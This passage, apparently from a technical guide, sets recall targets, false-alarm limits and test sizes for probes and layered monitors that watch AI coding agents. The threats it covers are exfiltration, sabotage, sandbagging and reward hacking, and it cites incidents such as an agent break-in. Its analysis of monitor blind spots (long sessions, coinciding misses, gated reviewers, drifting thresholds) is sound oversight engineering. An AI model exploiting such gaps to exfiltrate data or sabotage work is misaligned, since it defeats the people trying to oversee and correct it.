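| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 99% to 99.9% |
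| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

A recall of 97.5% falls in the lowest band, but it would be wrong to call the probe "SIL 1" because these figures cover random hardware failures. A valve may stick once in a few hundred uses because of wear, and a second valve of the same type probably won't stick at the same moment. A probe instead misses an attempt because its training data lacked similar cases or because the team chose the wrong signal, and it will miss the same attempt again if the agent repeats it.

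The standard treats such errors as systematic failures. To claim a level, a system must meet that level's requirements for hardware, software and systematic integrity. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a reliability target alone would leave out programming errors and mistakes in the specification. The engineering company ABB tells its customers that the evidence for a level is "far more than a quantitative exercise". Some of the measures the standard prescribes would suit a probe, such as controlling modifications and having skilled people write the specification. Others, such as choosing a suitable programming language, do little for a classifier whose errors come from its training data.

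Even the numerical match depends on how often the monitor has to act. For functions that must act frequently or continuously, IEC 61508 instead uses dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one in about ten years. A monitor with 97.5% recall that faces 20 attempts a year misses one every two years. If 20 a year counts as frequent and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the monitor doesn't reach SIL 1.

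The standard's vocabulary may be more useful to a monitoring team than its bands. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish between the required level, which comes from the risk analysis, the claimed level, based on design and tests, and the achieved level, based on operating experience. The 97.5% is a required recall because it follows from the loss budget and doesn't depend on any probe.

### One attempt or many

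Copying a repository with one command gives the monitor one chance. If the agent has to send the repository in five parts, and the first alarm stops it, the monitor has five. At 50% recall on each part, all five get through unseen with a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. In general, if the agent needs n successful actions and the misses are independent,

chance of complete success = (1 − recall per action)ⁿ

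To keep this below 2.5% over five actions, the monitor needs a recall of only about 52% on each.

This leniency is justified only if the early parts are worthless without the rest. In a long series, an average of one part gets out before the first catch at 50% recall, and an average of four at 20%. If losing a single source file would be serious, each file counts as a separate attempt, and the monitor needs the full 97.5% recall for each one.

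The first detection must also stop the agent, which is difficult when many sessions run at once. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in left about 1,300 transcripts. Whether these count as one attempt or many depends on the response to an alarm, since a workable definition of one attempt is everything that a single correct response would stop. If a monitor scored each transcript separately and one alarm shut down every agent, even a recall of 1% would almost certainly have produced the necessary alarm. If each alarm stopped only its own session, a monitor with 99% recall would have left about 13 agents running. The duty to block network access for all sessions after a second alarm therefore changes the required recall, because it turns what would otherwise be many attempts into one.

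### Misses that coincide

Many attempts involve several steps that a probe could catch. For example, an attempt to send out repository contents might have four such steps, and the probe might have 60% recall on each. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one step is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97.4%, almost exactly what the budget requires. But if the probe always misses either all four steps or none, the chance is 60%, the same as with a single step.

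In a third possible case, the agent mistakes an outside server for an internal one on a fifth of attempts, so the signal is absent from every step of those attempts. On the rest, the probe catches each step 75% of the time. The recall per step is again 60%, but the probe catches just under 80% of attempts. A test that reports only the recall per step gives the same result for all three cases, although the expected losses range from about 0.05 to 0.8 a year.

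The probe's misses at different steps are probably not independent, since all the steps in a session share one model, one task and much of the same text. The organisation should therefore stage whole attempts and count how many the probe catches at any step before the deadline. An estimate made by raising the per-step miss rate to the power of the number of steps should be treated as optimistic unless someone has checked that the misses are independent.

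When two monitors watch the same session, their combined recall depends on how much their misses overlap. If a probe and a text monitor each catch 80% of attempts and either can raise the alarm, together they catch 96% if their misses are independent and 80% if their misses coincide. Goodfire found that probes caught reward hacking (gaming a task to earn reward) that monitors of written reasoning missed, which is evidence against complete overlap. To calculate the combined recall, a team also needs the probe's recall on the cases that the text monitor misses. If that were 30%, the pair would catch 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 86%.

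### When one layer gates the next

Adding a monitor can also lower recall if it can dismiss another monitor's alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's layered system for monitoring its internal agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag.

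Probes need little enough compute to run on all traffic, so the later monitoring stages have to read only a small part of it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrived at the same basic design, with probes referring cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model and classify the user's input and the model's output together, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and classify the input alone. Both companies built these systems to catch misuse by users, so their results are a poor guide to the recall a team could expect against a misaligned agent, whose instructions may be entirely harmless.

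When one layer gates the next, an attempt leads to a response only if every layer passes it on. The recalls multiply:

overall recall = recall of layer 1 × recall of layer 2 on what layer 1 passes × …

A probe that catches 98% of attempts and a reviewer that confirms 95% of those have an overall recall of about 93%. In the illustrative deployment, that would lead to 0.14 losses a year, nearly three times the budget. To reach an overall recall of 97.5%, two equal layers would each need 98.7% (the square root of 0.975), and four would each need 99.4%. Knowing that a first layer flags 98% of staged attacks is therefore not enough to determine overall recall, since later layers may discard some of them.

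Coinciding misses do much less damage here. If the 2% of cases that the probe misses are all among the 5% that the reviewer would have rejected, the overall recall is 95%. If there is no overlap, it is 93%. When either monitor can raise the alarm alone, overlap lowers recall instead. The same pair catches everything if their misses never coincide, but only 98% if the reviewer misses every case that the probe misses. A team therefore needs to know how its layers connect before deciding whether they should fail on different cases.

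The random 5% sample adds little to recall for a single attempt. If the probes catch 80% of attempts, the sample raises the share reaching the reviewer from 80% to 81%. It helps much more when a probe repeatedly misses the same type of attempt. Suppose the illustrative agent makes 20 attempts a year of a type that its probe never detects. The sample gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one reaches the reviewer, when otherwise none would, and the review may then reveal a blind spot that the organisation can fix. The reviewing model would have to read about 500 extra sessions a day.

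Each layer's recall can change when the company releases a new model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a warning from OpenAI, which found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessors. If future generations showed similar declines, OpenAI expected to have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misalignment with its current systems, and it was looking into alternatives, including activation-based methods. In a gated system, a good probe can't make up for a reviewer that gets worse. If the reviewer's recall in the two-layer example fell from 95% to 80%, overall recall would fall to 78%, and the illustrative organisation could expect a loss about every two years instead of every seven. It would have to let the probe's strongest alarms bypass the reviewer, or find a reviewer that relies less on what the agent writes.

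### The attempt rate is a guess

All these calculations assume 20 attempts a year, and nobody knows the real number. An organisation can use its own logs to estimate the rate of accidents, such as an agent misreading a request and deleting live data, but deliberate attempts are much harder to count.

Blockchain News gives one of the few relevant figures. In the five months to March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of internal agent runs produced no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 moderate ones, many of them from red-teaming, in which testers provoke misbehaviour on purpose. When an event hasn't occurred in N trials, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ N with 95% confidence. If N is 20 million, the illustrative organisation, with 3.65 million sessions a year, could expect at most about 0.55 highest-severity alerts a year. If every attempt produced an alert, the required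 recall would be only 9%.

Adopting that figure would be rash. Alerts count only the attempts that a monitor caught, so if OpenAI's monitor caught half of them, the upper limit on attempts would double and the required recall would exceed 50%. The rate of attempts can also change abruptly. The break-in at Hugging Face happened four months after that quiet period ended. It came from a benchmark run rather than everyday coding, but a budget based on the quiet months would have left the organisation unprepared for a change in its models or their tasks.

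The next table keeps the tolerable losses at 0.05 a year and varies the other two inputs.

| Attempts a year | Other safeguards fail 1% of the time | 10% of the time | Always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No monitor needed | 75% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 75% | 97.5% | 99.75% |
| 200 | 97.5% | 99.75% | 99.975% |

A tenfold error in the attempt rate can therefore move the required recall from a level a simple probe might achieve to one that a few hundred test cases could not verify. HSE Blog notes that LOPA uses order-of-magnitude estimates, so the last digit of 97.5% is not reliable. The calculation shows that the monitor must cut losses by a factor of about 40. Better inputs might change that factor to 10 or 100, making the required recall 90% or 99%.

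Cautious estimates compound when they are used for every input. Doubling the attempts, doubling the failure rate of the other safeguards and halving the tolerable losses raises the required recall from 97.5% to 99.7%, which cuts the allowed miss rate to an eighth. A team that can't meet such a target may stop taking it seriously. It is better to use best estimates for all three inputs and add one safety margin at the end, where everyone can see it.

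A team can also solve the formula for the attempt rate. The probe that caught 82% of Raghav's leaks would keep the example organisation within its budget for up to 2.8 attempts a year. Managers may find it easier to judge whether to expect fewer than three attempts a year than whether 82% recall is good enough. For a single catastrophic theft, the organisation can drop the rate and set a limit on the share of attempts that succeed, as in the earlier fault tree.

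If the requirement does assume a rate of attempts, it should state that rate, because results from operation can then show that it is wrong. With 20 attempts a year and 97.5% recall, the organisation should catch 19 or 20. If it has caught 40 by June, the assumed rate was too low and the required recall must go up. Catching none is harder to interpret, since the agent could have made no attempts or the monitor could have missed them all.

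### Setting recall for the worst class

Because a probe's misses are systematic, an average can conceal a class of attempts that it hardly detects. A probe that catches 99% of attempts in nine tenths of cases and 40% in the rest has an average recall of 93%. In the illustrative deployment, 18 of the 20 attempts would be in the easy class and two in the hard one:

easy class: 18 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.018 losses a year  
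hard class: 2 × 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.12 losses a year

The hard class accounts for a tenth of the attempts but 87% of the expected losses. Even with 100% recall on the easy class, expected losses would still be more than twice the organisation's budget. They would fall within the budget if recall on the hard class rose to 84% and the mix of attempts stayed the same.

That proviso is hard to defend, because the mix could change with a new model or a new kind of task, and a model trying to avoid detection might favour the attempts that the monitor is most likely to miss. If all 20 attempts fell in the hard class, the organisation could expect 1.2 losses a year. Requiring 97.5% recall in every class ensures that overall recall is at least 97.5%, whatever the mix.

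Differences of this size do occur. The Gemini probe that missed about 14% of short attack prompts missed almost all of the very long ones. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study of text-based monitors, in which AI models reading agents' logs caught about 98% of reward hacking but 71% to 81% of sandbagging. All the sandbagging cases were synthetic. In a test set with nine cases of reward hacking for every case of sandbagging, an auditor that caught 98% of the reward hacking and 75% of the sandbagging would catch nearly 96% overall. A team might approve it on that basis, even though the illustrative budget requires 90% for sandbagging.

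The classes should come from the loss scenarios, with further divisions for conditions known to affect a probe, such as session length. Very fine divisions aren't practical because each class needs enough staged attempts for a meaningful test. The recall entry for the first exfiltration duty could then read: "At least 97.5% of attempts in every listed class, with 95% confidence, assuming 20 attempts a year and other safeguards that stop 90% of them."

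Some classes may never reach the target. If the hard class in the example stayed at 40% recall, the other safeguards would have to fail on fewer than 2.7% of its attempts, instead of 10%, to keep the total within budget. The organisation could also restrict what the agent may do in those sessions. If the hard class consisted of very long sessions, the organisation could cut off outside network access after a certain number of steps.

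## Setting the false-alarm limit and the threshold

The requirements need a limit on false alarms because a monitor could otherwise meet any recall target by flagging every session. The limit depends on how many alarms people can investigate. Suppose the illustrative organisation's reviewers have 25 hours a day between them and each alarm takes half an hour. They can handle 50 alarms a day. Almost all of the 10,000 daily sessions are harmless, so the monitor may flag at most 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5% of harmless sessions.

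A limit of fifty a day is generous by the standards of AI companies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's human reviewers receive about 50 agent transcripts a week, after a second stage has filtered out false positives. OpenAI's 1,000 or so moderate alerts in five months come to roughly seven a day. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor that raised these alerts also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is mildly reassuring, although employees report only what they notice.

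The eight duties in the illustrative deployment share the same reviewers, and so the same 50 alarms a day. The 50 don't have to be split evenly, at about six per duty. The sandbagging monitor runs only during capability tests, so on most days it needs none. The placeholder limit of 0.1% for the first exfiltration duty would use ten of the 50. For simplicity, the calculations below give all 50 to that duty.

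### Steps and sessions

The probe scores steps, while the reviewers open sessions. If a harmless session contains n steps, each with a false-positive rate p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao shows how fast this grows. A rate of 5% for each scored item becomes 22.6% over five items, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over 20. The illustrative sessions have 20 steps, so a probe with a false-positive rate of 5% per step would flag about 6,400 harmless sessions a day. Turning the formula round gives the rate per step that keeps sessions within 0.5%:

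1 − (1 − 0.005)^(1/20) ≈ 0.025%

False alarms within a session probably cluster, just as misses do. Without assuming independence, we know only that the session rate lies between p and n × p. At 0.025% per step, it is between 0.025% and 0.5%. The limit is therefore safe, but it may be much too strict. If the false alarms cluster completely, the monitor will flag two or three harmless sessions a day when the reviewers could have handled 50, and the threshold will miss attempts that a lower one would catch.

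A better way to set the threshold is to use the highest step score in each session. That score determines whether the session raises an alarm, so its distribution already reflects any clustering of high scores within sessions. The probe can still hold a single command when that step's score crosses the threshold.

In industrial monitoring, too, a percentage alone doesn't show how often false alarms will interrupt someone, because a detector that decides less often raises fewer of them at the same false-positive rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tests detectors that decide every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. For these detectors, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

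### Why most alarms are false

With 20 attempts a year and 97.5% recall, the exfiltration probe raises 19.5 real alarms a year. At 50 a day, it also raises 18,250 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 18,250) ≈ 1 in 940

If four reviewers divided the work equally, each would see a real attempt about once every 75 days.

People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge an alarm, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to computer security. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day and faces two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about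 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

Only one in 940 of the illustrative probe's alarms is real, far below 2%. Raising recall from 97.5% to 100% would improve that only to about one in 910, while cutting false alarms to five a day would improve it to one in 95. For half the alarms to be real, the probe could flag only one harmless session in about 187,000.

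Axelsson's remark about reviewers was a judgement rather than a measurement, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) partly supports it. The paper describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments for people to check. In some cases the reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The support is only partial because Anthropic doesn't say that the reviewers were tired of false alarms. But dismissing real alarms has the same effect on recall whatever the cause. If reviewers in the illustrative organisation dismissed one real alarm in ten, overall recall would fall from 97.5% to about 88%, and expected losses would rise to nearly five times the budget.

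A monitor can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. One session in 182,500 contains an attempt, but among the sessions the probe flags, one in 940 does. Anthropic narrowed its search in a similar way when it checked about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan that took little compute flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found only the four incidents that the company already knew about. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, which is too many for a team of people to review.

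*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that Axelsson's problem persists and argues for analysing false positives as closely as true positives. For example, if one harmless release script causes 15 of the 50 daily alarms, adding sessions with that script to the training data, labelled harmless, could free almost a third of the reviewers' time.

### Pause, second review or human

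If every alarm ended its session, the illustrative organisation would end more than 900 harmless sessions for each attempt it stopped. Holding the suspicious command for half an hour would be less disruptive, but engineers would still wait up to a combined 25 hours a day. That delay may be acceptable for preventing the theft of a repository, since it affects only one session in 200, but it would be excessive for a duty whose harm people can easily undo.

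AI companies have chosen different defaults for alarms that remain uncertain. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's layered monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default is sensible when alarms at this level are rare. But the activity can continue while the teams decide, so the rule would not stop a single command that copies a repository.

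For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags an action, the system blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm there wastes a test run. In the illustrative deployment it would interrupt an engineer's work, so the same response would be harder to justify.

A second automated review can make the alarms that reach people much more credible. *Agentic Security* (2026) expresses the gain in odds. Each stage has a likelihood ratio, its recall divided by its false-positive rate. If the stages err independently,

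odds that an alarm is real = odds before monitoring × ratio of stage 1 × ratio of stage 2

For the illustrative probe, the first ratio is 0.975 ÷ 0.005 = 195. Suppose a language model reviews each flagged session and wrongly passes 2% of the harmless ones on to people. To keep overall recall at 97.5%, the probe and the reviewer must each catch 98.7% of the attempts they see. People then get one false alarm a day instead of 50, and about one alarm in 20 is real.

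The gain shrinks quickly if the two stages make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* models this overlap as the share of first-stage errors that the reviewer copies. If that share is 20%, the reviewer passes on about 22% of the harmless sessions it reviews, people get 11 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 200 is real. At 100%, the reviewer adds only delay. The paper warns that two prompts to the same model come close to this. A probe followed by a text reviewer at least uses two kinds of evidence, but the organisation should measure the overlap before relying on this setup.

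Adding a second stage also allows the first to raise more false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests from users. The first stage escalates exchanges rather than refusing them, so it can have many more false positives. In one version, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. A later version, which uses a linear probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic after the last stage. That would be five sessions a day in the illustrative deployment. The false-alarm limit should apply to the last stage, where an alarm interrupts somebody. The illustrative probe could flag 500 harmless sessions a day if the reviewer discarded 450 of them.

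Two thresholds can separate these responses, as in the Gemini cascade of Kramár and colleagues, where only the uncertain cases go to a language model. In the illustrative deployment, a score above the lower threshold could hold the command for the few seconds an automated review takes, and a score above the upper one could page a person immediately.

### Finding the score that respects the limit

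To set a threshold, the organisation collects harmless sessions that it didn't use to train the probe and sorts them by their highest step score. With 10,000 sessions and a limit of 0.5%, a threshold at the 50th-highest score would flag 0.5% of the sample, but it would exceed the limit on future sessions about half the time because a sample is never exactly typical.

Gao uses a standard statistical rule to add a margin. Take the strictest case, in which the threshold is the highest score among m harmless sessions. The threshold is too low only if none of the m sessions came from the top-scoring fraction α of all harmless sessions, where α is the limit. The chance of that is (1 − α)^m. Keeping it at or below δ requires

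m ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), certifying a false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, a limit of 0.5% requires 598, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. With fewer cases, no threshold can be certified, and Gao's rule is to switch the alarm off and say so.

The minimum number of harmless sessions is enough to support the false-alarm limit, but it can lower recall because one unusual session sets the threshold. More data allow a lower threshold. With 10,000 sessions, the illustrative organisation could set its threshold at about the 39th-highest score, rather than the 50th, to have 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

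A busy service can easily collect harmless sessions without labeling each one, since at 20 attempts a year only about one day in 18 would include an attempt. Getting independent sessions is harder. If one engineer's script opens 300 nearly identical sessions, they count as closer to one session than to 300. Steps from the same session can't be counted separately either, so the 598 can't come from 30 sessions of 20 steps.

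The threshold also has only certain useful values. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* points out that the measured false-positive rate jumps whenever the threshold passes another normal sample's score. No threshold produces the rates in between, although charts often draw a sloping line through them. The paper therefore reports detection at the last achievable point within the limit. This matters most for strict limits, where the jumps are widest.

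Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for Google DeepMind's Gemini probes differently, by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The weights reflect how rare real attacks are and how little harm comes from occasionally flagging a security question. This method makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't cap the number of alarms, so a team with a fixed number of reviewers still has to check the resulting alarm rate.

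That rate can differ greatly between kinds of traffic. One of the Gemini probes flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and 82.14% of very long ones. It also caught every long attack, so a team that measured only recall would have thought it excellent. The probe the researchers selected for further work flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.71% of the harmless security questions. In the illustrative deployment, a probe like that would interrupt the organisation's security engineers about ten times as often as their colleagues. The false-alarm limit, like the recall target, should therefore apply to each important class of session, and each class needs its own 598 harmless examples.

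The organisation should keep the threshold fixed between reviews rather than let software adjust it continuously to hold the number of alarms at 50. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a monitor that adapts to slow, harmless change will also adapt to a slow fault that resembles it, so the alarm rate will stay on target while the fault goes undetected. If the illustrative agent gradually began to copy more code to outside servers, a self-adjusting threshold would rise along with the agent's scores. The organisation should investigate any lasting rise in alarms before recalibrating.

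### Gao's contract for an alarm

A probe's score in a study supports an alarm only if the study and the alarm concern the same thing. Gao proposes an Operational Validity Contract, a list of eight fields that a team must settle before it tests the monitor. The right-hand column applies these fields to the first exfiltration duty in the illustrative deployment.

| Field | What it settles | Illustrative entry |
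| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | What the score predicts | The agent is about to send repository contents outside |
| Observability | What a text monitor could see at the same moment | The whole session so far, including the reasoning |
| Identity | What may not appear in both training and test data | An engineer's task, with all its sessions |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | After the agent writes the command and before it runs |
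| Unit | What uses up one alarm | One session |
| Comparator | The rival monitor, with its data and computing power | A text classifier trained on the same labelled sessions |
| Calibration | The data and the rule that fix the threshold | 10,000 recent harmless sessions; 39th-highest score |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review work and harm from intervening | Half an hour for the reviewer and for the engineer |

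Several of these fields, such as the behaviour and the deadline, also appear in the exfiltration requirement. The identity and comparator fields are new. The identity field prevents a probe from scoring well merely because it has already seen the same task. The comparator field tests whether reading activations was worthwhile, given that the best possible text monitor could match any probe. The contract has no field for exclusions, so it can't replace the requirement.

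Gao also separates three claims that a study might make:

- **Representation accessibility:** a probe can rank new cases by reading activations, so the information is there to be read.
- **Restricted predictive value:** activations improve on a good text monitor that sees the same history, by more than chance would explain.
- **Alarm-policy validity:** a threshold fixed in advance keeps false alarms within the limit and catches enough harmful cases, in a test with enough of both.

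Most published AUROC figures support only the first claim. A team that deploys an alarm relies on the third.

### Four monitors put to the test

Gao applied the contract to four existing tasks and required a recall of at least 80% at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. The table gives the results for the main activation probe on each task.

| What the probe predicted | Harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | Recall at the 5% limit | Recall at the 10% limit | Actual false-positive rate at the 10% limit |
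| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an input is high-stakes (Models Under Pressure) | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Whether a small model will refuse a request (LASR) | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Whether a web agent's task will fail (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

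None of the four tasks reached alarm-policy validity, for different reasons. On the first two, the alarms stayed within the false-alarm limits but missed too many cases. Adding activations to text features raised recall at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2% on the first task and from 61.3% to 71.9% on the second. Gao credits both tasks with restricted predictive value. About a fifth of the test requests in the refusal task had also appeared in its training data, but the improvement held when Gao removed them.

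The web-agent task failed before recall was considered, because it had only 23 independent harmless cases and a 10% false-alarm limit requires 29. The alarm therefore stayed off. Gao insists on reporting this as an abstention, since a monitor that never sounds an alarm would otherwise appear to have a perfect false-positive rate.

AgentDojo is the closest of the four to the illustrative deployment, because the probe reads an agent's activations just before the agent acts. The probe predicts whether the agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Gao ran each case ten times and counted alarms per case, as if a user might retry the same task. A second probe that averaged the activations over the whole request reached an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

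These two results are compatible. The AUROC compares single attempts across the whole range of scores, but the threshold was set using the highest score from each set of up to ten harmless attempts. It had to lie above almost all of those maximum scores, and no harmful attempt in the test scored above it.

The 10% limit failed in a different way. The calibration data gave 95% confidence that the main probe's false-positive rate would be at most 8.9%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for the probe, 20.0% for the text monitor and 20.0% for the two combined. Gao calculates that the probe would produce so many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. They evidently didn't, although the model and the threshold had not changed. The formula for m does not protect against such a shift. False-positive rates also varied by task.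 At the 5% limit, the text monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack tasks.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can produce a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on the refusal task, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Training for the 5% limit instead cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so this kind of training does not reliably help.

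The study is too small to show that activation monitors generally fail, and Gao doesn't claim that it does. Both agent tests use one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo covers one kind of attack, and its 38 harmful cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. The web-agent test covers one application. Gao analysed the first two tasks after seeing earlier results on them, and did not measure the reviewers' workload or the downsides of blocking an action.

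The choice of ten attempts per case also affects the results. When Gao used one attempt per case, the combined monitor's recall at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 95.7%, depending on the attempt. This instability makes the exact recall figures weak evidence. The mismatch between calibration and test is stronger evidence, and it applies to any organisation whose engineers change their tools or tasks. The illustrative organisation has far more harmless sessions than Gao had, so it could easily certify a threshold and still find a month later that the threshold no longer holds.

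### When recall and the limit conflict

Suppose the illustrative exfiltration probe catches 80% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 97.5% only at a rate of 4%. The organisation can meet either requirement but not both, since a 4% rate means 400 false alarms a day, which would take 200 hours to review.

Restricting the agent is the first thing to try, because it reduces losses even when the monitor misses. If the other safeguards let through only 1% of attempts, for example, the probe would already meet the required 75% at its original threshold. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. In April 2026 it also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process, because its monitors were flagging problems there faster than people could deal with them. The drawback of restrictions is that engineers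 lose some convenience or time.

Narrowing the duty can help if the organisation drops only sessions in which the loss can't happen. Suppose just 1,250 of the 10,000 daily sessions can reach the outside network. A limit of 50 alarms a day then allows a false-positive rate of 4% in those sessions, which the probe needs for 97.5% recall. However, the agent also makes legitimate transfers in those sessions, so their false-positive rate may be higher than average, and the organisation would have to measure it again on them alone. Narrowing the behaviour is riskier because it can exclude real losses. If the duty covered only transfers of whole directories, there would be fewer alarms, but the theft of a single valuable file would become an exclusion that needs another safeguard.

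Adding a second layer leaves the duty unchanged. The probe runs at the looser threshold, and an automated reviewer must discard at least 350 of the 400 harmless sessions it receives each day. The reviewer must also forward almost every real attempt, because the overall recall is the product of the two layers' recalls. The extra computing is modest, since the reviewer reads about 4% of the traffic. OpenAI puts the overhead of its own multistage monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, though this varies widely with the kind of work.

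If none of these is enough, the organisation should leave the requirement at 97.5% and record that the monitor achieves 80%. In the illustrative deployment, it would also record that it expects 0.4 losses a year against a budget of 0.05, and name the manager who accepted the difference. Raising the threshold until the queue looks manageable, without recalculating recall, creates the same gap and leaves nobody responsible for it.

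## Testing a monitor against its requirement

In the illustrative deployment, the first exfiltration duty now requires at least 97.5% recall, with 95% confidence, and at most 50 false alarms a day. The organisation can test the false-alarm limit on its own traffic, which is almost entirely harmless. It needs examples of attempted theft to test recall, but it may never have seen one.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

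If a monitor's true recall is r, the chance that it catches all of n independent attempts is rⁿ. A monitor that falls just short of 97.5% should pass the test by luck at most 5% of the time, which requires

0.975ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.975 ≈ 118.3

The monitor must therefore catch 119 attempts without a miss to pass the test. It must catch 59 to show the 95% recall required for sabotage, 29 for the 90% required for sandbagging, and 598 for the 99.5% required for changes to access settings. These numbers apply to each class of attempt separately, so an exfiltration duty with five classes needs 595 attempts.

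A test that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. Allowing one or two gives them a better chance but takes more attempts.

| Misses allowed | Attempts needed to show 97.5% recall | Chance of passing with a true recall of 99% | Chance of passing with a true recall of 99.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 119 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it runs 119 attempts and adds 69 more to reach the second row whenever it sees exactly one miss, a monitor with a recall of 97.5% will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

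The attempts also have to be independent. Twenty reruns of one staged theft with different file names are closer to one case than to 20. An attempt counts as caught only if the whole response works in time, so if the probe's score crosses the threshold but the command still runs, the test should record a miss.

### Staged attempts and replayed incidents

When attempts are rare, an organisation can't measure recall by auditing a random sample of the sessions that the monitor didn't flag. With 20 attempts a year and 97.5% recall, the monitor misses an average of one attempt every two years, and a 5% sample would include one of those misses about every 40 years. If recall were 80%, the sample would include one miss about every five years, so a year without findings would be almost no evidence that recall is 97.5% rather than 80%.

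An audit can measure recall for common behaviour. Suppose the illustrative agent misread a request and deleted live data 2,000 times a year, and the monitor missed a tenth of those cases. The same 5% sample would contain about ten of the 200 missed cases each year.

If the behaviour is rare, the organisation has to stage attempts at it. Engineers take a loss scenario, set it up in a copy of the repository with a harmless server replacing the outside one, and instruct the agent to carry it out. People who didn't build the monitor should write the cases, because its builders are likely to stage the attempts they trained it on. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test six claims inside AI companies, one of which is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment if one occurred.

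Real incidents are a second source. OpenAI tests its layered system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and adds red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Incidents are valuable because nobody designed them with a monitor in mind, but an organisation will have few of them, and only those somebody noticed.

A text monitor needs only the transcript to replay an incident, but a probe needs the activations, so the team has to run the transcript through the model again. Raghav did this with every saved prompt and found that the model's replies closely matched the originals. Rerunning the model isn't always possible. Henry reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. An organisation that wants to replay incidents through a probe should keep the weights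 of every model it has deployed.

If the model has changed since the incident, the new model will be reading text it didn't write. This may matter less than it seems, because Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on text that other models wrote, and the probes still worked on the agents' own sessions.

### Sabotage: high AUROC, moderate recall

The same study has some of the most detailed results on sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 of their 163,016 transcripts to detect knowing falsehoods, then ran the probes on two sets of staged agent sessions.

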